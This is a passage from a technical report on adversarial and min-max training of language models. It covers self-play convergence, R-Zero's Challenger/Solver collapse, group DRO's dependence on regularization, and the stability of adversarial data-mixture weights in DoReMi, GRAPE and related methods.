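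*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to practice because it analyzes policies with shared parameters instead of tabular ones. It proves that even simple self-play can converge in the last iterate with high probability, but its analysis also suggests that self-play's stability may be limited. The paper therefore adds a proximal step, which keeps each new policy close to the previous one, and tests the resulting method on language models.

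Another approach is to use the average that already converges. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) proves that, for a large family of games, a simple conversion turns a method whose average converges into one whose last iterate does. Averaging is harder with language models because averaging their weights is not the same as averaging their responses. Wang and colleagues think storing and running many past models takes too many resources.

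The mathematics therefore gives clear reason to expect cycling when preferences are circular and damping is weak. The language model experiments show that several remedies are usable, but not how often plain self-play would cycle without them.

### Setting problems for another model

In Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, a Challenger writes math problems and a Solver tries to solve them. Both start as copies of the same model and take turns training. No human supplies answers, so the Solver answers each problem ten times and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that agree with this label, the Challenger's main reward is

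$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac12\right|$$

The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree, so it does best with problems of medium difficulty. A strict min-max adversary would get its highest reward when the Solver fails every time. Because the Challenger and Solver partly cooperate, the saddle-point theory doesn't directly apply.

The table shows average scores on math benchmarks, which rose at first and then fell from their peaks.

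| Model size | Start | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Larger models peaked later, and all three were still better at step 60 than at the start. The main results of Huang and colleagues use 45 Solver steps, and label quality was already declining by then. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the share of correct labels fell from 79 percent in the first iteration to 63 percent in the third.

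In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's average score rose from 46.2 before training to a peak of 49.1 in round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten.

The first was invalid problems, such as ones with missing or contradictory conditions. The share of the Challenger's problems that were valid fell from 76.5 percent in round one to 39.5 percent in round five. R-Zero keeps only problems on which the Solver's answers partly agree, and this filter lowered the valid share further, to 27.6 percent. An ill-posed problem can easily split the Solver's answers, so it may look like a valid problem of medium difficulty.

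Li and colleagues tested whether the invalid problems hurt the model's performance. They trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 problems that were identical except that one contained 507 invalid problems and the other contained repaired versions of them. The model scored 46.5 with the invalid problems and 49.9 with the repaired ones.

The second problem was repetition. By round five, the five most common problem types made up 69 percent of the Solver's training data, up from 17 percent in round one. R-Zero penalizes repeated wording, but the Challenger could avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same task. In one sample, the penalty's grouping method split the most common type into 22 groups.

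The repaired method, R-Quest, first teaches the Solver to recognize invalid problems, using labels from a stronger model. The Challenger then loses reward for invalid problems and gets none for repeating problem types. The two models still train in alternation, but the score stayed above R-Zero's best in all ten rounds and reached 51.9 in the last. Training still collapsed late in the run without the validity check, and the decline was milder when only the repetition check was removed. Alternation was therefore not enough to cause the collapse by itself.

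*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a min-max game. A single 3-billion-parameter model plays a Proposer, a Solver and a Judge. One third of the Proposer's reward is a difficulty term, equal to one minus the average score the Judge gives the Solver. On its own, this term would directly oppose the Solver. The other two thirds reward well-formed questions and correct formatting, and questions with low quality scores don't enter the training pool. Chen and colleagues chose this mixture because rewarding difficulty alone could encourage unsolvable questions.

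The model improved for more than 250 steps, compared with the 45 Solver steps reported for R-Zero. The best version, which used some existing questions as examples, raised the average score across many benchmarks from 55.3 to 59.9. Without the quality filter, the average reached only 56.2. The two methods use different models, tasks and rewards, so the step counts are not a controlled comparison of stability.

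The R-Zero collapse shows that a reward based on a model's own answers can degrade over time. By round ten, the Solver's most common answer was correct for only about 2 percent of the valid problems that Li and colleagues sampled, so training mostly reinforced mistakes. This failure is closest to the training signal turning to noise, and it can happen without cycling or divergence. It could be worse with a strictly min-max Challenger, which would earn the highest possible reward for an unsolvable problem.

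## Does group DRO depend on heavy regularization in language models?

Group DRO, whose adversary only reweights predefined groups of data, is thought to work only with heavy regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. This view comes largely from experiments on classifiers by Sagawa and colleagues. Their argument applies to models that can reach almost zero training loss, which a language model normally can't do during pretraining. Fine-tuning is closer to that situation, but it's unclear from experiments on models above a billion parameters whether it needs the same regularization.

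### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on three datasets, each containing a shortcut that works for most examples. They built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, but 95 percent of each kind appear against the matching background in the training set. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model must recognize blond hair, which is rare among the men. In MultiNLI, negation words suggest a contradiction.

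Each combination of a label and a shortcut feature forms a group, which gives four groups in each image dataset and six in MultiNLI. The smallest group in Waterbirds is waterbirds on land, with 56 of 4,795 images, and the smallest in CelebA is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770. The image classifier was ResNet50, and the text classifier was BERT, a pretrained model with about 110 million parameters.

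The table shows accuracy on the worst group of the test data, in percent.

| Dataset | Training | Average risk | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | to convergence | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
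| MultiNLI | to convergence | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

For models trained to convergence, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. With early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by nearly 12 points, while average accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 81.4 percent.

### Why zero training loss leaves the adversary nothing to do

Losses can't be negative, so an average loss of zero means that every example and every group has a loss of zero. A model that fits the training data perfectly is therefore optimal for both average risk and group DRO, and no choice of group weights can raise its loss.

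The argument also holds approximately when the average loss is small but not zero. If a group makes up a share p of the data and the average loss is ε, the group's loss is at most ε/p. The smallest MultiNLI group makes up about 0.74 percent of the training set, so its loss is at most 136 times the average, or less than 0.014 when the average is 0.0001.

In the runs to convergence, both methods classified at least 99 percent of the worst training group correctly on all three datasets. The adversary had worked as intended, because the model had learned the rare examples. But the model had partly memorized them, which didn't help it classify new examples of the same kind. It therefore failed because it generalized poorly, not because training was unstable, and an optimizer that found the saddle point faster or more smoothly would not have fixed this.

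Waterbirds is a partial exception. Both methods reached 100 percent training accuracy in every group, yet group DRO scored 17 points higher on the worst test group. This is consistent with the zero-loss argument. A large network can fit the same training data in many ways, and although all of these solutions minimize both objectives, the two methods may arrive at different ones.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that in some cases reweighting the training examples leads to the same final model as ERM. For example, suppose a linear model with three parameters is trained on two examples, with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first example changes only the first parameter, the second changes only the second, and neither changes the third. Giving the second example ten times the weight makes the second parameter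 reach the right value sooner, but the final model is the same.

Their theorem covers linear models with more parameters than examples and very wide neural networks, under squared loss. In these settings, group DRO ends at or very near the average-risk solution if the example weights settle at positive values, the learning rate is small enough and training continues indefinitely. Zhai and colleagues also show that a regularization penalty changes this only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Real networks have finite width and train for a limited time, so the example weights can still affect which solution they reach, as they may have done on Waterbirds.

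### What counted as heavy regularization

Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways to keep the models from fitting the training data perfectly. One was an ℓ₂ penalty, λ‖θ‖², which penalizes large weights. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA, a 1,000-fold increase, and to 1.0 for Waterbirds, a 10,000-fold increase. The penalty here limits how closely the model can fit the data, whereas the penalties discussed earlier were used to damp cycling.

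When a model can't fit the training data perfectly, reducing errors on some groups means accepting more on others, and the balance depends on the training objective. Under the strong penalty, average-risk training got only 36 percent of the worst Waterbirds training group right, because misclassifying a few dozen images hardly affects the average. Group DRO got 97.5 percent right. The penalty therefore hurt the rare group on its own and helped only when combined with group DRO's adversary.

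Stronger penalties did not help BERT. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values of the penalty strength λ from 0.01 to 10, and the worst-group results were similar to those without a penalty or worse. Early stopping did work on MultiNLI. Group DRO failed when training ran to convergence, with 20 passes through the data, but succeeded when training stopped after three, the number BERT's developers recommend. "Heavy regularization" therefore describes the image experiments well, but the successful BERT run simply used an ordinary training length.

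Their third measure corrects for the fact that small groups generalize worse. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. They therefore added a term to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant chosen by validation. The added term doesn't depend on the model, but it makes the adversary favor small groups. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, it adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56-image group and 0.03 to that of the largest group, which has 3,498 images. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 percent on CelebA. They did not test it on MultiNLI.

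For a group of a million documents, the same C would add only 0.002. The correction matters for groups of tens or thousands of examples, which are common in fine-tuning but not among pretraining domains.

### Simpler ways to balance the groups

If the main problem is that some groups are rare, sampling them more often might be enough. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with sampling all groups equally often. After tuning, equal sampling came within a few points of group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0 against 91.4 percent) and CelebA (83.3 against 88.9). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8 percent, below both minimizing average risk (66.4) and group DRO (77.7). They suggest that equal sampling overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Unlike group DRO, fixed sampling can't reduce a group's weight once the model handles that group well.

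Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They added CivilComments, a set of online comments in which a model must recognize toxicity without relying on mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. For each method and dataset, they ran 50 random combinations of settings five times each. They also measured how much accuracy fell when they allowed only weak regularization, meaning no early stopping and a small weight penalty. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent, with averages over the three earlier datasets and CivilComments.

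| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Change with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | −9.4 |
| Sampling groups equally | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | −12.0 |
| Cutting all groups to the smallest size | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | −10.3 |

When regularization was weak, average-risk training lost almost as much as group DRO, whose lead shrank only from 7.0 to 6.1 points. This looks less severe than the original result, perhaps because Idrissi and colleagues trained the text models for at most seven epochs (passes through the data) instead of 20. On these benchmarks, sensitivity to regularization therefore comes largely from fine-tuning on data with rare groups, whichever objective is used.

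Cutting the groups to equal size barely depended on regularization, but it discards a lot of data. For MultiNLI, it leaves six groups of 1,521 examples each, about 4 percent of the training set. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is why group DRO did so much better there. Negation appears in only a small part of MultiNLI, so the model still needs the rest of the data to learn the task. Group DRO can correct a mild shortcut without discarding any of it.

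Early stopping also requires a way to choose when to stop. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings and checkpoints by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO lost 14.9 points, more than it lost with weak regularization. Researchers who use early stopping for this purpose therefore need group labels in the validation data too.

Later work found the same decline without any adversary. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on CivilComments, sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often, and saw worst-group accuracy collapse over a long run. They attribute the collapse to overfitting, because the model sees each rare-group example many times, and report that well-timed early stopping appears to reduce it. Early-stopped group DRO remains a standard baseline, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding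 Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) calls it the most competitive version of the method.

### Do larger models make the problem worse?

A larger model might need more regularization because it can memorize more. But a larger pretrained model may also start with better features and need the shortcut less.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained models of different sizes to minimize average risk. Larger pretrained models consistently did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made little difference on CelebA. Models trained from scratch didn't improve with size, which suggests that pretraining caused the gain. Group DRO still generally did better than minimizing average risk, so Pham and colleagues recommend it when group labels are available.

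LaBonte and colleagues found that larger models generally do better when the training data are suitably balanced by label. On unbalanced data, or with the wrong balancing method, larger models were no better or did worse. The gains from size reached 40 points for models that didn't fit the training data perfectly and 12 points for those that did.

LaBonte and colleagues also report that BERT never fully fits MultiNLI, which seems to conflict with the near-perfect training accuracy in the original experiments. The difference may be partly one of definition, because they count only 100 percent training accuracy as a full fit, and the original BERT model reached 99.9 percent. Their models had between 3.4 and 101 million parameters, so even the largest was about a tenth of the size treated as large language model scale in this report.

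### Why pretraining breaks the argument

The zero-loss argument applies only if the model can bring the loss on every example close to zero. In MultiNLI, each pair of sentences has one label, and BERT can memorize it. In language modeling, however, the same words can have several reasonable continuations. If two words each follow a phrase half the time, a model that gives each a probability of ½ still has an average loss of −log ½, or about 0.69. It can lower this loss only by memorizing which word came next in each document.

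A language model trained in a single pass through its data has little opportunity to overfit. It computes its loss on each batch before training on that batch, so the training loss is an estimate of the loss on new text, and there is almost no gap between the two for regularization to close. The groups keep competing for the model's limited capacity throughout training, so the adversary's weights continue to affect what it learns. Sagawa and colleagues note that earlier work applied group DRO to generative models, where trade-offs between losses arise naturally.

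Group DRO can still need heavy regularization if the model sees some data many times. Suppose a domain contains 1 billion tokens and the adversary gives it 10 percent of a 100-billion-token run. The model then trains on that domain ten times. If it starts to memorize the text, the domain's training loss falls, and the adversary lowers the domain's weight even if the model is no better on new text of that kind. Computing the group losses on held-out text would avoid this error. In *DoReMi*, the final model trained on a fixed mixture, so any overfitting to a small domain in that run would come from the mixture, not from an adversary changing the weights during training.

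### Fine-tuning on preferences

Fine-tuning often involves several passes through a few thousand examples, which is closer to the BERT experiments. Reward models are a likely example. They learn from comparisons in which a person chooses the better of two responses, and a model with billions of parameters could memorize the single label from each comparison. The loss can't reach zero if the dataset contains conflicting judgments of the same two responses, but many datasets contain only one judgment per comparison.

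Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on such comparisons without a separate reward model. Let h measure how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference model. The DPO loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

It approaches zero only as h grows without limit, so the model can keep reducing its loss by becoming more and more certain about the training examples. A variant called identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a different loss:

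$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO's loss is lowest at a finite value of h and rises if h goes beyond it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes IPO as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit. But the zero-loss argument still applies to IPO. If the comparisons don't contradict each other, a flexible enough model can reach the target value of h on all of them, which makes every group's loss zero.

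Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, combined group DRO with both losses. They call the method GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of the same name. Their largest test used Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with each country as a group. The model had to prefer a country's most common answer to another answer chosen at random. Of the 2,539 examples, 80 percent were for training.

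Over five runs, group-robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO, and reduced the differences between countries. The adversary put more weight on two countries for which the model had done worst before preference training. This is direct evidence that group DRO can help a language model with more than a billion parameters.

The result from Ramesh and colleagues is weaker evidence about regularization, because they used several safeguards at once. Besides using IPO, they divided the learning rate by ten and halved the adversary's step size whenever the worst-group validation loss failed to improve for 4,000 iterations. They say this schedule keeps training stable and makes it converge. It also works somewhat like early stopping, since the model changes little after a few cuts. IPO itself was probably a loose constraint, because with β = 0.01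 the target for h is 50, which means raising the preferred answer's relative odds by a factor of e⁵⁰.

Their smaller experiments, which used simple linear models trained on 300 artificial comparisons from two groups, show that IPO doesn't reliably prevent overfitting. In some versions of the task, group-robust IPO overfitted and chose worse actions for the worst group than ordinary IPO did, even though its worst-group validation loss was lower. Group-robust DPO performed best in those versions. The choice of loss therefore mattered, but not as the usual account of DPO and IPO would predict.

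*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after two epochs of ordinary DPO, which the paper labels early stopping, and after four. With the longer training, its average score on 39 benchmark tasks fell only from 0.397 to 0.389. These tasks measure general abilities rather than performance for the worst group of users, so they could miss the kind of failure seen in MultiNLI. The paper's robust method also guards against a broad range of shifts in the data instead of reweighting predefined groups. The method in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal and Sasnauskas, 2025) does the same, and it made reward models more accurate on datasets they had not trained on. Neither result shows how much regularization group DRO would need.

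### Reinforcement learning at 1.7 to 8 billion parameters

Panaganti and colleagues trained the largest group DRO models discussed here, grouping math problems by how often the model solved them. Compared with ordinary GRPO, group DRO raised the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 50.7 to 55.7 percent at 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3 to 63.7 percent at 4 billion and from 62.0 to 67.6 percent at 8 billion.

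Both the baseline and the group DRO runs use a KL penalty toward the starting model, and the reported scores come from each run's best checkpoint. Choosing the best checkpoint has the same effect as early stopping, so the scores don't show what happens if training continues. They are also averages over benchmarks, not accuracies on the worst group.

The zero-loss argument has to be adapted for reinforcement learning. GRPO measures rewards relative to their mean, so before an update changes the model, the reward part of its loss averages to zero for every problem, however hard. A loss of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model has solved the problem. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) makes the related point that methods from supervised learning don't account for the limited reliability of reinforcement learning losses as a measure of performance, or for differences between tasks in how often the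 gradient is zero.

The closest equivalent of a perfect fit is a model that always solves its training problems. Problems that are always solved give GRPO no learning signal, whatever weight the adversary assigns them. In Panaganti and colleagues' experiments, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still had about 45 percent of its training problems in the hardest group after 605 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that group was almost empty after 430 steps, and most problems were in the two easiest groups. So larger models may exhaust a fixed set of problems sooner, which would bring them closer to the conditions under which group DRO stopped helping BERT.

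## Do worst-group data weights stay stable in language model training?

In group DRO, the weights on the groups should change during training, because the model's weakest group changes. The weights are unstable if they follow noise in the measured losses, or if a group's weight stays high long after that group has stopped being the weakest. Both problems occurred when researchers applied the standard update rule to a 3-billion-parameter model. Runs at up to 8 billion parameters have done better than ordinary training, but they used extra safeguards on the weights.

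### From sudden switches to gradual updates

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) presents an early version of group DRO for language models. It was motivated by a failure of ordinary training. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, but one trained on 10 percent reviews and 90 percent news had a perplexity of 43. The method automatically sorted the training sentences into 10 topics and concentrated on those where the model performed worst. To allow for differences in difficulty, it subtracted from each topic's loss the loss of a very simple language model fitted to that topic, an early form of excess loss.

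The adversary can give a topic at most 1/α times its normal share, where α is between 0 and 1. It ranks the topics by their average loss so far and, starting with the highest loss, gives each topic the maximum share until the shares add up to 1.

Suppose three topics make up 20, 70 and 10 percent of the data, their average losses are 40, 39.9 and 60, and α is 0.2. The third topic gets its maximum of 50 percent of the training weight, the first topic gets the other 50 percent, and the second gets nothing. If the second topic's measured loss then rises only slightly, from 39.9 to 40.1, half of the training weight moves from the first topic to the second.

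Oren and colleagues report that the method can be unstable when α is small. With α = 0.01, for example, the model would learn from about 1 percent of the data at 100 times the normal weight. They kept α at 0.2 or higher, gave every topic at least a tenth of its normal weight, and replaced the plain average of past losses with a moving average that favors recent ones. With these changes, training reliably reached similar validation losses, and perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training.

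Sagawa and colleagues, who also saw instability with this kind of rule, replaced it with the exponentiated-gradient update:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Here q_g is the weight of group g, L_g is its measured loss and η is the step size. Small differences in loss now cause small changes in weight. With η = 0.1, if one group's loss is 0.1 higher than another's, its weight grows by only 1 percent relative to the other's in one step.

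They consider this gradual change important for stability and for their convergence proof, which covers only convex losses and the average iterate. The proof also assumes that the loss has an upper limit, and the error bound grows with that limit and with the number of groups. The guarantee is therefore weaker if the losses can spike, even when they are convex.

### How one bad reading can last

The exponentiated-gradient update removes the sudden switches but adds up noise. After T steps from equal weights, the ratio between the weights of groups g and h satisfies

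$$\log \frac{q_g}{q_h} = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(L_{g,t} - L_{h,t}\big)$$

The weights therefore depend on the sum of all past differences in loss, in which the first step counts as much as the last.

Suppose three groups have equal weights, the step size is 0.1 and losses are scaled so that the normal value is 1. If one group has a single loss reading of 30, its weight grows by a factor of e³, while the others grow by a factor of e^0.1. Its share rises from 33 percent to about 90 percent. If all the losses are equal from then on, every weight grows by the same factor, so the share stays at 90 percent. To return to 33 percent, the group would need a loss 0.1 below the others' for 290 steps.

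Ordinary noise also accumulates in the weights. Suppose two groups are equally hard, but the measured difference between their losses varies randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.4. After 1,000 independent measurements, the sum of these differences has a standard deviation of about 12.6. With a step size of 0.1, one group typically ends up with about 3.5 times the other's weight, even though the two are equally hard.

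In real training, the model's response works against this drift. Extra weight on a group usually makes the model better at it, so the group's loss falls below the others' and its weight declines. The same feedback made the two-group example in the section on cycling settle. This feedback is weak if the model learns slowly or the group has little left to learn.

### DoReMi and its averaged weights

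DoReMi limits the accumulation of noise in two ways. Xie and colleagues mix in 0.1 percent of uniform weighting after every update, and they average the weights over the whole run. In the three-group example, the mixing would remove half of the extra share in about 700 steps. Over 200,000 steps, the length of the run on their main dataset, the spike would change the average weight by only about 0.3 percentage points. But if the run ended 150 steps after the spike, the group's share would still be 82 percent, even with the mixing. These safeguards therefore work much better in long pretraining runs than in short fine-tuning runs.

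DoReMi also clips each token's excess loss at zero, because the group DRO optimizer requires nonnegative losses. Clipping sets no upper limit, so it doesn't protect against spikes. It can also bias the average excess loss upward. If the model is 0.5 better than the reference model on half of a domain's tokens and 0.5 worse on the other half, the true average is zero, but the clipped average is 0.25. A domain on which the two models disagree a lot can therefore gain weight even if they are equally good at it overall.

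The main result used The Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains. The domain weights changed quickly during the first 50,000 steps and then settled, with both the 280-million-parameter proxy and a 1-billion-parameter one. This is evidence against slow cycling. But the published curves are heavily smoothed, so they don't show how much the weights jumped from one step to the next.

The two proxies settled on quite different mixtures. The table shows the weights of some large domains, in percent.

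| Domain | Default weights | 280-million proxy | 1-billion proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2 | 60.6 | 12.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5 | 10.2 | 32.9 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 8.5 | 1.1 | 14.6 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| ArXiv | 10.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |

Turning one proxy model's mixture into the other's would mean moving about 57 percent of the weight between domains. Xie and colleagues consider the overall patterns similar except for which web collection dominates, and they suggest that several good mixtures may exist. With only two runs, each at a different size, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from size and how much from chance.

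The benefit of the learned weights varied less across proxy sizes than the weights themselves did. Four 8-billion-parameter models, trained on mixtures from proxies of 70 million, 150 million, 280 million and 1 billion parameters, all had lower perplexity than the baseline on every domain. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 20.0 percent with the default weights, 26.6 percent with the weights from the 280-million-parameter proxy and 22.4 percent with those from the 1-billion-parameter proxy. The 8-billion-parameter models trained on fixed weights, so these results are not evidence of how the min-max loop behaves at that size.

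The larger proxy models trained with the min-max objective did worse than ordinary models of the same size. The 280-million-parameter proxy had lower perplexity than the ordinary model on 19 of the 22 domains, but the proxies with 510 million, 760 million and 1 billion parameters were worse on average and didn't beat the ordinary model on any domain. The final weights were still useful at these sizes, because ordinary models trained on the resulting mixtures beat the baseline on 15 to 19 domains.

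Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxies perform poorly because DoReMi multiplies their losses by the weights instead of drawing more text from the heavily weighted domains. Each batch of 512 examples contains about 23 from every domain, whatever the weights are. If Pile-CC has 61 percent of the weight, its 23 or so examples dominate the update, which makes it noisier. But the 280-million-parameter proxy was trained the same way and did well, so this can't be the whole explanation. The domain weights also settled at 1 billion parameters, so cycling and divergence don't seem to be the cause of the poor results.

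A test on a second dataset gives better evidence that the chosen weights aren't noise. The researchers repeated the procedure, each time training a new reference model on data sampled with the previous round's weights. The share of filtered web pages rose from 44 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second and third, while the share of forums fell from 16 percent to 4 percent and stayed there. The final weights resembled those an earlier team had tuned using results on the test tasks.

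Excess loss was essential. When the adversary used the model's raw loss instead, training with the resulting weights produced a 280-million-parameter model that did no better than the baseline on any domain. A stable adversary can therefore still produce a bad mixture if it uses the wrong loss.

Later methods have tried to choose data mixtures without a worst-case adversary. *DoGE* (2023) favors the domains whose training updates help most with the target text or tasks, and reports robust results across proxy model sizes.

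### GRAPE and the slowest task

Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, brought the adversary back in a different role. Their method changes the training mixture during the main run, so it has no separate proxy. The adversary puts weights on a set of target tasks, such as science questions and everyday reasoning, and the other player chooses a mixture of training domains that helps with the heavily weighted tasks. If a task's loss goes from l_t to l_{t+1} in one step, the method measures its progress as

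$$r_t = \frac{l_t - l_{t+1}}{l_t}$$

The adversary gives more weight to the tasks with the lowest r, which is the drop in a task's loss divided by its current loss. This measure needs no reference model, and the division makes easy and hard tasks more comparable. In practice, the method estimates the drop from gradients instead of measuring the loss twice.

Fan and colleagues update both sets of weights every 100 steps in their main experiments, and add a penalty for moving far from the previous weights. For a given set of readings, this penalty gives the same formula as the exponentiated-gradient update, where a stronger penalty means a smaller step size. The penalty limits each change, but noise can still accumulate across updates.

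They trained models of 125 million and 700 million parameters from scratch and tested them on six reasoning benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training mixture | 125 million | 700 million |
|---|---|---|
| All domains equally often | 40.9 | 48.1 |
| DoGE | 42.5 | 48.7 |
| GRAPE | 44.2 | 49.6 |

In the larger model, the adversary first gave more weight to school science questions, then shifted toward physical and everyday reasoning. A working adversary should produce this kind of steady shift. But late in training, the task weights became highly concentrated on a single task, while in the smaller model they stayed spread over several. Fan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to conflicts between tasks.

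A worst-case adversary should concentrate its weight on one task if that task really is improving most slowly, but accumulated noise can produce the same pattern. The larger model's final accuracy was at least as high as the equal-mixture model's on all six benchmarks, so the concentration didn't cause an obvious collapse. Comparing two sizes isn't enough to show that the problem grows with scale, and both models have fewer than a billion parameters.

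They also tested a moving average, with mixed results. The standard version had the lowest loss on 7 of 12 sets of target tasks, and they report that averaging could make the weights adapt too slowly. This is weak evidence about averaging in general, because they smoothed only the loss in the denominator of r, and most of the noise probably comes from the small difference in the numerator.

### Grouping problems by difficulty at 1.7 to 8 billion parameters

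Panaganti and colleagues group math problems by the model's current success rate and rely on two safeguards mentioned at the start. One is hysteresis, a margin that a problem's success rate must cross before the problem changes groups. Without it, a problem with a success rate near 30 percent could keep moving between two groups.

The other safeguard is smoothing, which avoids adding up all past losses. For each group b, they keep a moving average S_b of the group's loss and calculate the weight directly from it:

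$$S_b \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,S_b + \beta\,L_b, \qquad w_b = e^{\eta S_b}$$

The number β sets how quickly old readings lose influence. If β = 0.1 and η = 1, a reading of 30 in the three-group example again raises a group's share from 33 to about 90 percent. But if the losses are equal afterwards, the share falls to 58 percent after 10 steps and 36 percent after 30. For further protection, the researchers limit S_b to a fixed range, mix in some uniform weighting and cap the factor by which a problem's update can grow.

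Weights that vary smoothly come at a price, because the model no longer trains on the strict worst case. If the adversary could see the exact losses, this kind of weighting would correspond to minimizing

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log \sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b}$$

where B is the number of groups. This quantity exceeds the highest group loss by at most (log B)/η. For 10 groups, the gap is at most 0.23 with η = 10 but up to 2.3 with η = 1. A smaller η therefore makes the weights less sensitive to noise but also makes the objective a looser approximation of the worst group's loss.

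In a small study on a set of competition math problems, Panaganti and colleagues compared their adversary with one from a simpler version of group DRO. The simpler adversary's weights collapsed onto about 12 groups, while theirs kept weight on about 24. The simpler adversary still raised accuracy on the worst group to 37.7 percent, from 33.9 percent with ordinary GRPO, and theirs raised it to 39.6 percent.

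In the main experiments, as reported in the section on regularization, average accuracy on the MATH 500 benchmark rose from 50.6 to 63.2 percent for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 72.1 to 75.8 percent for the one with 4 billion and from 73.5 to 76.2 percent for the one with 8 billion. These are good results for group DRO with models this large, and they show that a protected adversary can help. But because the runs used the safeguards, they don't show that the plain rule is stable at this scale.

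It's also unclear how closely the weights followed difficulty, because the adversary updates them using the GRPO loss. At the first update on a batch, the reward part of that loss averages zero, as explained earlier, so any difference between groups comes from the KL penalty. Later updates on the same batch can add differences in the reward part, but these don't necessarily reflect problem difficulty.

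The same team also tested an adversary that changes how many answers the model writes for each problem instead of changing the loss weights. The average stays at four, so more answers for one group mean fewer for another. The gains were similar. The share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts reached 56.1, 62.3 and 67.8 percent at the three sizes, within 1.5 points of the results with adversarial loss weights.

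### A 3-billion-parameter run with weights that got stuck

The clearest failure of the plain rule in a large language model is in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter student model to imitate three teacher models, which specialized in math, code and following instructions. The student generated its own answers, and the teacher for that domain provided a target distribution for each token. The loss was the KL divergence between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The group DRO adversary adjusted the three domain weights after each of 150 steps.

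The measured losses often did not reliably identify the worst domain. Over 145 steps, the domain with the highest measured loss changed 52 times. In more than half of the steps without spikes, the gap between the two highest losses was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. The update rule doesn't account for this uncertainty, so a gap caused by noise moves the weights as much as a real gap of the same size.

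The measured loss for code rose to about 30 times its typical level within a dozen steps. The weight on code went from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end of training, even though code was no longer the worst domain. The spike happened despite a fairly large sample of 1,024 prompts per step, about 410 of them for code.

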